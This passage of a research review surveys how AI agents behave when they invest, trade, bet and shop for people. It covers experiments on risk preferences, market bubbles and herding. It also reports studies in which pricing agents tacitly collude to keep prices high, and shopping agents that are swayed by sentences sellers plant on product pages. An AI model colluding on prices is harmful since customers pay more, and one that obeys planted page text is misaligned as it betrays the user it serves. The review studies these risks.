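None of the nine models had any information about the particular human they were acting for. A model that becomes more cautious for "a human" is applying a general assumption about people, which will be wrong for anyone whose attitude to risk is unusual.

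### Instructions or examples

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of telling an agent one's attitude to risk. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and kept 267 for the analysis, after excluding those whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had at least a minute to write, and their earlier choices stayed on the screen.

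Two of the 13 pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly better or much higher in expected value. Five were hard, with closer values or more possible outcomes. The other six tested whether people follow expected utility. For example, one pair might offer a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $40, and a related pair a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility must choose the same prize in both. But many people take the sure $30 in the first pair and try for $40 in the second. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind, which economists call Allais-type.

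Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each person, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent her 13 choices and the other her instructions. Both agents predicted her choices in 13 new pairs, and she also made those choices herself. A random draw decided whether her own choices or an agent's determined her bonus, so poor instructions could cost her money. This design avoids the problem of paying a model, because the person receives the winnings.

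| Type of pair | Agent shown her choices | Agent given her instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 pairs) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (5 pairs) | 69% | 66% |
| Tests of expected utility (6 pairs) | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 pairs | 74% | 71% |

With only two of the 13 choices, the agent did as well on average as the one with instructions, provided the two came from the hard pairs or from the tests of expected utility. Two easy choices raised its score only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way. A bank that wanted to learn about a client from a few questions should therefore choose questions that its clients answer differently.

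Words can convey a preference about as well as choices can, but most people don't find the right words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's choices, an agent using those instructions matched 73% of the person's later choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, and "highest" and "chance" a fifth as often. An agent could therefore ask a client to make a few choices, draft a description of her attitude to risk and let her correct it. The quality of the drafts would matter, since instructions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own.

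The experiment gives choices an advantage over instructions, because people playing for a few dollars have no particular purpose for the money and so have little to explain. A saver can write "I need $15,000 in ten years for a deposit", which gives an agent more information than two lottery choices would.

The results of a negotiation also depend on who wrote the agent's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The writer's gender and personality helped to explain how well the agent did, although the agent had no access to either. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a new source of inequality. Two savers with the same attitude to risk could then hold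 different portfolios because one of them writes better instructions.

### Who does better with which method

Ellis and Huang report large differences between people. The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. They also asked each person which agent she wanted to act for her. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which isn't reliably different from a coin toss.

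However, these figures may be weak evidence about the people. The two agents made different predictions in 25% of cases, or about three pairs per person, so two or three choices usually decided which agent counted as better. The overall scores imply that the agent with choices was right in about 57% of the disagreements. If it had the same 57% chance of being right for every person, chance alone would make it better for about 49% of them and worse for 29%, with 22% tied. This is close to what Ellis and Huang observed. If chance did decide the winner in this way, nobody could be expected to predict it, and a longer test might show that people choose better than the 56% suggests.

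There is better evidence that the gap between the two agents depends on a person's Allais-type inconsistencies. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each inconsistency lowered the score of the agent given instructions by 4.1 points and the score of the agent given choices by 2.6 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with these inconsistencies have preferences with more parts, which are harder to put into words.

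When a client's instructions conflicted with her past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The past choices were right slightly more often, so Claude relied too heavily on the instructions if the goal was prediction. A client might still prefer this, because she can change an instruction when her circumstances change but can't change her past choices. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference between the models to the companies' training methods, but comparing two finished models can't confirm that.

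### How good is a 74% match?

A score of 74% means the agent correctly predicted about 9.6 of 13 choices, compared with 8.5 for an agent with no information about the person. Knowing the person's 13 earlier choices therefore added about one correct prediction. No agent can reach 100% if people don't choose consistently, so this gain may be less disappointing than it seems.

Suppose a woman takes her favourite option 85% of the time and the other one 15% of the time. If she faces the same pair twice, she gives the same answer with a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. An agent that knows her perfectly will always predict her favourite and be right 85% of the time. Another woman might be certain about half the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. She also repeats 75% of her choices, but a perfect agent can predict only 75% of them. The best possible score therefore depends on the repeat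 rate and on how the uncertainty is spread:

| Choices people repeat | Best possible match |
|---|---|
| 65% | 65% to 77% |
| 75% | 75% to 85% |
| 85% | 85% to 92% |
| 95% | 95% to 97% |

An agent that scores 74% has little room to improve if people repeat about 70% of their choices in pairs like these, but a lot if they repeat 95%. Ellis and Huang changed the details of every pair between the two rounds, so their experiment can't measure how often people repeat their choices. Asking the same people the second set of questions again a week later would measure this.

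For comparison, a standard model with constant relative risk aversion, fitted to each person's 13 choices, predicted 75% of their later choices, about the same as the agent. This suggests that both were close to a common limit. The limit could come from people's inconsistency or from how little can be learned from 13 choices, and more data would help only with the second.

A match rate also counts every miss equally. Picking the wrong fund costs a client almost nothing if she barely prefers one to the other, but a single bad choice about her whole savings could cost her a lot. A better score would add up the value lost through the agent's mistakes.

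Simulated users avoid the problem that real people choose inconsistently. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) simulate a decision maker with known preferences and show her choices to a language model. They then ask the model for recommendations in new problems and compare these with what she would have wanted. The model learned some kinds of preferences reliably but persistently failed to learn others. A certificate based on an average user could therefore hide poor service to particular groups of clients, so an evaluator should report results separately for each type of preference.

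Wang and colleagues gave small open models up to 40 examples of choices that followed a target utility function, but the models' accuracy on new lotteries did not improve. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two examples were enough to help Claude Opus 4.5. The most likely reason for the difference is that Opus 4.5 is far more capable and could reason before it answered, but the lotteries also differed, so nobody can be sure. A company shouldn't assume that a cheaper model will learn from examples just because an expensive one does.

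### Setting the attitude by prompt or by training

A developer who knows what attitude to risk the model should have can try to set it directly, most easily by telling the model to be cautious or aggressive. Wang and colleagues did this before giving six small models the financial-planning questionnaire, where a higher score means more tolerance for risk. All six models' scores moved in the intended direction, some by a lot. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 15.9 when told to be cautious and 44.6 when told to be aggressive.

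But "cautious" doesn't specify how much risk to take, and clients who need quite different portfolios might all use the word. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts can change the direction of a model's attitude to risk but not set its level.

Fine-tuning is more precise. Wang and colleagues trained the same models on choices generated by six different formulas, including logarithmic utility, a strongly risk-seeking function and one from prospect theory. Their better method trained the model to prefer the formula's choice to the alternative. After training, the models made the target choice in 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Even the formulas could predict only 94% to almost 100% of the target choices, because those choices included some randomness. The training changed the models' answers about financial risks much more than their answers about health, recreation or social life.

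Buchanan and Foster went further and tried to install a particular number. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the portfolio formula whose β measures risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they put the target β into their score-gap equation to calculate how far apart the scores for "A" and "B" ought to be. The training then adjusted the model to reduce the squared distance between its actual score gap and this target. On new pairs, Buchanan and Foster estimated β again:

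| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 (more cautious) | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but this is inconsistent with its reported standard errors, because both estimates miss their targets by more than three standard errors. The misses are too small to matter to an investor. For the cautious version, the coefficient of relative risk aversion would be about 0.91 instead of 0.90.

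Even a model with the right β sometimes picks the option it values less. Suppose the cautious version must choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 10% return and a 35% standard deviation. It prefers the first but should pick it only about 58% of the time at a temperature of 1. An operator could fix this by setting the temperature close to zero.

The training also had side effects on the checks for irrelevant changes. Both versions treated identical portfolios more equally than the original model did. But the cautious version became more sensitive to a clearly worse third option, and its score on that check fell from 0.92 to 0.80. An evaluator should therefore repeat all the checks after fine-tuning, not just the estimate of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster also tested only single-token answers, so they don't know whether the trained attitude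 persists when the model reasons at length.

Before an agent can be fine-tuned to match a client's attitude to risk, someone has to measure that attitude. Wang and colleagues suggest surveying the client, but different measures gave very different coefficients in Charness and colleagues' Dutch panel. Such errors are far larger than any that Buchanan and Foster's training introduced. For now, fine-tuning seems best suited to producing a few agents with different fixed attitudes, so that clients can choose one after seeing what each would do with their money.

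### Copied mistakes

An agent that copies its user's choices will also copy her mistakes. Under Ellis and Huang's match rate, if she misreads a question and picks a lottery that is worse in every respect, the agent scores a point only if it predicts that choice. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences can be unclear, for example when she favours the present over the future in a way she later regrets.

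An agent can safely correct a user who picks the worse of two lotteries, because nobody wants that lottery after seeing that it is worse. It is harder to say whether someone who takes the sure $30 and then tries for the $40 has made a mistake. The combination violates expected utility theory, but Buchak and others have developed theories of rational choice that allow it. A person may also stand by both choices after hearing the argument against combining them.

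A client can also have conflicting attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who dislikes short-term losses but also fears having too little money at retirement. Suppose a fund gains 20% or loses 10% each year with equal probability. A saver who looks at one year at a time sees an even chance of a loss and may refuse to invest. But over ten independent years, the chance of ending with less than she started with is only 17%, and her money grows by 63% on average. An agent that learned from her yearly choices would keep her out of the fund, while one that learned from her choice about the whole decade might invest her money in it.

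Clatterbuck and colleagues note that developers may prefer not to match a user's attitude if it rests on errors in reasoning. But a developer who overrides clients whenever they seem mistaken can justify almost any portfolio, including the one that earns it the highest fees. For the saver with two attitudes, the agent could show her the yearly and ten-year odds side by side and ask which attitude she wants it to follow. If she still refuses the fund after seeing both, the agent has good reason to treat her refusal as a preference rather than an error.

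## What happens to markets when many traders use AI agents?

If many savers let the same few models trade for them, markets may be calmer on most days but fall more sharply on the rest. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this risk, because it depends on how many agents make the same choice at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 savers each hold $10,000 in the same share fund, and each has a 5% chance of selling on any day. If they decide independently, about 50 sell on a typical day, and the number is between 36 and 64 on about 95% of days. Buyers with $1 million a day to spend can easily absorb these sales.

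If all 1,000 savers instead use copies of one agent, whose selling rule triggers on 5% of days, they all sell on those days and nobody sells on the rest. When they sell, they offer $10 million of shares, but buyers want only $1 million. An evaluator who tested a single saver's agent would measure a 5% chance of selling in both cases.

Partial agreement between the savers is enough to cause trouble. If n savers each sell with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two savers' decisions, the standard deviation of the number of sellers is

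√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

This gives 7 sellers when ρ is 0, 69 when ρ is 0.1, and 218 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about ten times the figure for independent savers.

Spreading the savers over five models would help if the models made their mistakes independently. At least 200 savers would then sell together on 23% of days, but all 1,000 would almost never do so. However, the models share much of their training text, so they may well make mistakes at the same time.

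Real agents won't be exact copies, since their clients have different holdings and write different instructions. But the consistency that makes a model predictable for one client also makes its copies behave alike. Even different models can behave alike, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in the 20-token gamble.

### Markets with a known value

In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced what is now a standard laboratory market for studying how groups of traders price an asset. People traded a share whose dividends followed known odds, so anyone could work out its fundamental value, or what its future dividends were worth. Prices still tended to rise well above that value and then crash.

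In the usual design, the fundamental value falls as the remaining dividends run out. If a share pays 0.7 on average in each of 20 periods and then expires, and cash earns no interest, it is worth 14 at the start and 0.7 before the last payment. Some people may overpay because they overlook this decline.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a version with a constant fundamental value. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In every period, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back each share for 14. The fundamental value is the average dividend divided by the interest rate, 0.7/0.05, which is also 14.

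A trader who pays 20 for a share gives up 1.00 of interest per period for an average dividend of 0.70, and gets only 14 back at the end. The purchase makes sense only if she can sell the share at a higher price. Risk aversion should lower a trader's offer to slightly below 14, so it can't explain a bubble.

Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and compared them with markets of 20 copies of one model. The table shows how far the price typically was from 14, calculated as the square root of their mean squared error. The figure for people is based on the average price across the human markets.

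| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to fundamental value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to fundamental value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Too low, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise with no crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

The models' errors were small compared with people's. Henning and colleagues describe models in general as "textbook-rational", but they class Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 as closer to human behavior than to textbook rationality. They also ran a market three times with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but the third produced a clear bubble.

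*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) repeated the experiment over 20 periods with 14 models, and the results varied far more. DeepSeek V3 kept the price within a few hundredths of 14. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 (70B) typically missed by more than 10, about half the error of human traders in Henning and colleagues' markets. The newer Llama 3.3, which is the same size, missed by about 0.2, so an update from the developer could change how a whole market behaves.

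The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. Right after a 10% price rise, agents raised their forecast of growth over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points, although the fundamental value never changed. They also traded on their forecasts more readily than human investors usually do. Many people expect prices to rise but never get round to buying, and this inertia, which the agents lack, slows a boom.

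Ouyang and Sui also report that agents tend to sell shares that have risen above their purchase price and keep those that have fallen below it, a human bias called the disposition effect. The evidence for this is weaker. They set the purchase price of the initial shares at 14, so an agent that sensibly sold an overpriced share would at first look like one with the bias.

In a further test, Ouyang and Sui added the same instruction to every agent in a market. Telling the agents to follow trends made bubbles larger, and telling them to focus on fundamental value made bubbles smaller. The researchers suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. Agents can more easily focus on fundamental value in a laboratory, where they are told what the share is worth, than in a real market, where they have to estimate it. The experiment also shows how a company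 could accidentally destabilize a market by sending one badly chosen sentence to all its customers' agents.

### A market that runs on forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles in a different laboratory market. They reproduced a 2008 experiment by the economist Cars Hommes, a co-author of the new study, and his colleagues. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. They do no trading themselves. The experimenter calculates each price from their forecasts:

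price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so their forecast seems nearly right. The participants don't know the equation, but they can work out the fundamental value from the dividend and the interest rate, which they do know.

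Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of six copies. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. These are some of their results:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% |
| People | 83% | 240% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% |
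| o3 | 100% | 142% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and three priced the asset at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to work out the fundamental value.

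They argue that these bubbles challenge Henning and colleagues' conclusion that markets of models are stable. Both studies find that some models price an asset almost perfectly, and the remaining disagreement may come from the tasks. In Henning and colleagues' market, a trader who buys a share at 20 and still holds it at the end loses money. In the other market, a forecaster never owns the asset and earns money only by predicting close to the next price. Forecasting the asset's fundamental value of 60 while the price is 900 earns nothing, so following the trend is sensible.

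GPT-4o Mini was one of the two worst models in Ouyang and Sui's trading market, but it formed no bubbles here. Because results can vary this much between tasks, an evaluator shouldn't call a model stabilizing after testing it in only one kind of market.

A market with several different models is more realistic. Saxena and colleagues ran the same market of six models 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, yet about half of the mixed-market runs produced a bubble. Another 30% stayed calm, and the rest were volatile without a full bubble. Some bubbles began after 25 quiet periods, so a regulator who watched only the first half of those runs would not have seen a problem.

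The researchers then placed one agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it adapted:

| Sixth agent | Its average earnings per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | not reported separately | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began with forecasts near 60 and switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned them little. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the fundamental value, which slowed the bubble. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the other forecasters' answers and acted on those predictions. It earned more and made the swings sharper. Both models had looked almost perfect in markets made up of their own copies, so testing them only there would not have revealed this difference.

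Gemini 3 Flash may have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes mentioned the price equation, which the instructions had left out, and it could identify the original experiment when asked. But it didn't simply repeat the published human results.

### Following the crowd

A bubble can also grow because traders copy one another. Economists call it herding when a trader ignores her own information and does what most earlier traders did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI models herd. They used an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

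In this experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see the current price and all earlier trades. Before each trade, they state what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A trader is herding if they would buy after either signal, following a run of purchases by others.

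In one version, everybody knows that news has arrived, and the price adjusts after each trade to fully reflect the information in it, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15% chance of news, so the price moves too slowly and traders can profit from herding.

Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In a presentation of the work, Hansen and Lee (2026) added a breakdown of the professionals' choices:

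| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **News certain** | | |
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the crowd | 5% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% |
| **News uncertain** | | |
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% |

Most of the remaining choices involved not trading after at least one of the signals.

The models avoided herding largely because they overlooked information. In one case with uncertain news, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated that after a blue signal the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, which made its expected value 30, and chose to sell. But the earlier purchases were evidence of good news and raised the expected value to about 83 even after a blue signal, so the model should have bought.

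The models herded in 47% of their decisions in the uncertain version once Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt when herding was optimal. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. A real trading firm couldn't write such a prompt, because it wouldn't know when the crowd was right. But the gain gives firms a reason to train agents to learn from other people's trades, so the absence of herding in off-the-shelf models may not last.

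Hansen and Lee suggest that less herding could mean fewer bubbles and more varied reactions to news. This holds only if agents have different information. In the experiment, each trader's signal is drawn separately, so the chance that eight traders all receive a wrong signal is about 1 in 15,000. But if eight copies of a model read the same misleading article, the chance that all eight are wrong could be 30%. None of them would be herding, because each would be following its own reading of the news. Hansen and Lee call this problem model monoculture and deliberately leave it to other research.

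One side experiment changed the colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, despite clear instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Across the four models, a quarter of decisions were wrong in this way, but in a market where every trader relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the decisions would have been wrong.

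### Prices that suit the sellers

Agents can also harm other people even when each agent does its job well. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate with the competitor.

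The market is the one Lu and colleagues later used for their pricing simulation, where self-interested sellers playing a single round charge 1.47 and a monopolist charges 1.93. The demand formula shows why high prices can last:

| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Units sold in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 | 73 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.67, seller 2 stays at 1.93 | 41 | 20 | 84 |

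A seller that cuts its price earns about 8 more in that round. If its competitor responds and both prices fall to 1.47, the seller then earns about 12 less in every later round than it did before the cut. An agent that aims for long-run profit therefore has a good reason not to cut its price, and customers then pay 31% more than they would at 1.47 and buy less.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using the 2023 version of GPT-4. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. As in Lu and colleagues' simulation, prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they mentioned undercutting. A business owner could easily write either set without thinking about competition law.

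The researchers tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up by returning to earlier points in the completed runs and replacing an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent then set higher prices than it did with its original notes. This is better evidence than the agents' explanations alone because it shows that changing the notes changes the price. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, which is how sellers punish undercutting in economic theory.

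GPT-4 is out of date, but Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision that the results also hold with GPT-5.2. They found similar results when the two firms used different pricing agents. Using a variety of agents protects a market against shared mistakes, but it may do little to prevent collusion, since two different agents can both work out that a price war would hurt their firms.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up the customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much to sell of each of several products and tended to specialize in different ones. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on Fish and colleagues' experiment to study how to prevent collusion.

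Something similar could happen in financial markets. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Winston Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms learned to coordinate their trades and earn more than they would have in a competitive market. Those algorithms learned by trial and error and were not language models, so it is unclear whether savers' agents would do the same. If they did, the market might look calm while other investors got worse prices.

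### Calmer markets or common failure

The evidence that AI agents would make markets calmer comes from experiments that gave them the information they needed to be right. In Henning and colleagues' market, the instructions included everything needed to calculate the share's value of 14. In Hansen and Lee's, each trader had a separate signal. Agents in real markets have to estimate what a company is worth, often from the same reports. If every agent in Henning and colleagues' market wrongly took the average dividend to be 1.0, they would all value the share at about 18.6 at the start, allowing for the buyback at 14. There would be little trading because the agents would agree on the value, and the price would start about a third too high.

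The evidence that AI agents would fail together is also incomplete. Nobody has shown that copies of a leading model, working for clients with different needs, would sell at the same time often enough to move a large market. *Machine Spirits* found bubbles in a task where forecasters couldn't lose a client's money, and half of its mixed-model runs produced no bubbles. Most of the models in these studies are also older than the ones savers now use.

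Both predictions can be true, as they are in the market with a thousand copies of one selling rule. That market has no sales on 19 days out of 20, so it looks safer than the market with independent sellers until the rule triggers. Average volatility over a few good months would therefore be the wrong evidence for deciding between the predictions. Given the shared errors found in the experiments, a regulator would be unwise to treat calm trading by agents as a sign of safety.

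Better evidence would come from markets that mix people with agents, which none of these trading or forecasting studies did. Researchers could start from Henning and colleagues' market, with 24 traders, and vary three things:

- **The share of agents:** none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the traders.
- **The number of models:** one model behind all the agents, or two, or six.
- **The source of information:** the dividend is no longer public, and traders receive either separate reports about it or the same report, which is sometimes misleading.

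If agents simply calm markets, prices should stay closer to fundamental value as the share of agents rises, even when the agents all read the same wrong report. If the greater danger is that agents fail together, a market whose agents all use one model should do well when they read separate reports and badly when they share one, and adding models should reduce the worst losses. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that adding models could instead make the outcome harder to predict, because the agents adapt to one another. The researchers should also record how closely the agents' orders agree, since this determines how many savers sell at once.

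Such an experiment would need many runs, because the failures that matter may be rare. If a market collapses in 5% of runs, six runs will most likely show no collapse, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With 12 people in each market, that means paying about 700 people for a single condition. It would be cheaper to search for dangerous combinations in markets with only agents, then bring in people to see whether they would buy when the agents all sell.

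## What are the risks to a person who delegates, and who answers for them?

An agent can lose a person's money by betting more after losses, by following a seller's cues, or by doing something she never authorized, and she may trust it too much to notice in time. It may also take more or less risk than she would, and many similar agents could harm a market. A regulated firm that gives advice through an agent is responsible for that advice, but a customer who connects her own agent to a brokerage account may have to bear the loss herself.

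### Larger bets after losses

People who have lost money often try to win it back with larger bets, a habit known as loss chasing. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in six models that played a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise lost it, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. The model could stop at any time, and the best decision was never to bet.

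In half the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could bet between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind:

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when free to choose | Average loss when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $52 |
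| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0% | 5.4% | $17 |

Part of this difference arises because a model betting $10 a round can't go bankrupt before its tenth round, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models, which had to bet a set amount in some games and could bet anything up to that amount in others. On average, the models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the amount.

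Another test on Llama 3.1 shows how this happens. When every bet was $70, the model usually quit after its first loss, and it went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose one bet size at the start and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could change its bet each round, up to $70, it always bet again after its first loss and went bankrupt in 85% of games. Its average bet was only $31, so it lost its money mostly by continuing to play.

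The evidence that the models raised their bets to recover losses is less clear. The share of the remaining money that they bet grew by an average of 58% after a loss, compared with 28% after a win. But the measure counts decreases as zero, so even a model that varied its bets at random would show an average increase. A loss also shrinks the remaining money, which makes a bet of the same size a larger share of it.

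The prompts also affected how often the models went bankrupt. Lee and colleagues added up to five sentences to the instructions, such as a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. Across four models that were free to choose their bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of these sentences to 59.0% with all five. In an investment game with similar odds, telling the models to set themselves a target raised the rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised their target during play. Lee and colleagues didn't test a target set by a client, so it is unclear whether "I need $15,000 for a flat" would have a similar effect.

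All six models are out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on the leading models of 2026. Newer models accept bad single gambles less often. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), when a gamble was worth less than the sure option, GPT-4o mini chose it 54% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3% for GPT-5.2. A model that declines such gambles may never start playing the slot machine, but single choices can't show what it would do after a loss.

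Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, tested newer models over a long series of bets. Five models received a simulated £100,000 to bet on the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football, at real bookmakers' odds. They had to bet on every match day, though a penny was enough. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet if the aim is the fastest long-run growth:

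share = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound bet. If a bet wins 55% of the time and a win doubles the stake (r = 1), the share is 10%. For Lee and colleagues' slot machine, where p is 0.3 and r is 2, the share is −5%, so a Kelly bettor would never play.

All five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs lost everything. The models lost mainly because they forecast matches less accurately than the bookmakers did. In some of the better runs, the models cut their bets instead of chasing losses. Claude Opus 4.6 did this after losing in one run, and GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets in another once it concluded that it couldn't beat the market.

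In one run, Kimi K2.5's errors did more damage than any tendency to gamble. The model wrote a correct program for the Kelly formula, which sets bet sizes, but never used it. It then accidentally bet about £114,000, 98% of the money it had left, on a single match.

### Choices swayed by sellers

An agent that shops or invests for someone reads pages that sellers have designed. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a tool that changes a web page just before the agent sees it. They had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop. The products came from the same category, and their prices differed by at most 50%. Sometimes the researchers added a sentence to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!"

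The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to an agent's chance of choosing a product. In the last column, the two products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
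| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Choosing the cheaper or better-rated product is usually sensible, so the strong response in the first two columns is not necessarily a mistake. The added sentences are more worrying because a seller can write them at no cost, though some would be useful information if they were true. The most effective was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, and the second most effective was an offer of two for the price of one.

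The results from Cherep and colleagues support the claim that some leading models of 2025 could be swayed much more easily than people, especially when nothing else distinguished the products. The researchers also write that the models were more susceptible than people in every respect they measured, but their figures don't support this for the added sentences. With the original ratings and prices, 9 of the 17 models responded less to them than people did. The human figures also come from only 30 participants.

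Current models are still vulnerable, at least to some methods. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, on 20 shopping tasks, three times each. It made the best purchase every time in a neutral shop but only 52% of the time in a shop that used eight sales methods at once. With one method at a time, the results varied widely:

| Method used by the shop | Best purchase |
|---|---|
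| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products placed prominently | 63% |
| Preferred products ranked first | 75% |
| Fees revealed late in the purchase | 83% |
| Preselected options and bundles | 90% |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | 98% |

The last figure is one failure in 60 attempts, which is hardly evidence of a weakness. The model went wrong mainly because of what the shop made easiest to find. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found a much larger effect from preselected options, which raised how often agents chose a product from about 50% to 92%. With more reasoning, the figure was still 86%.

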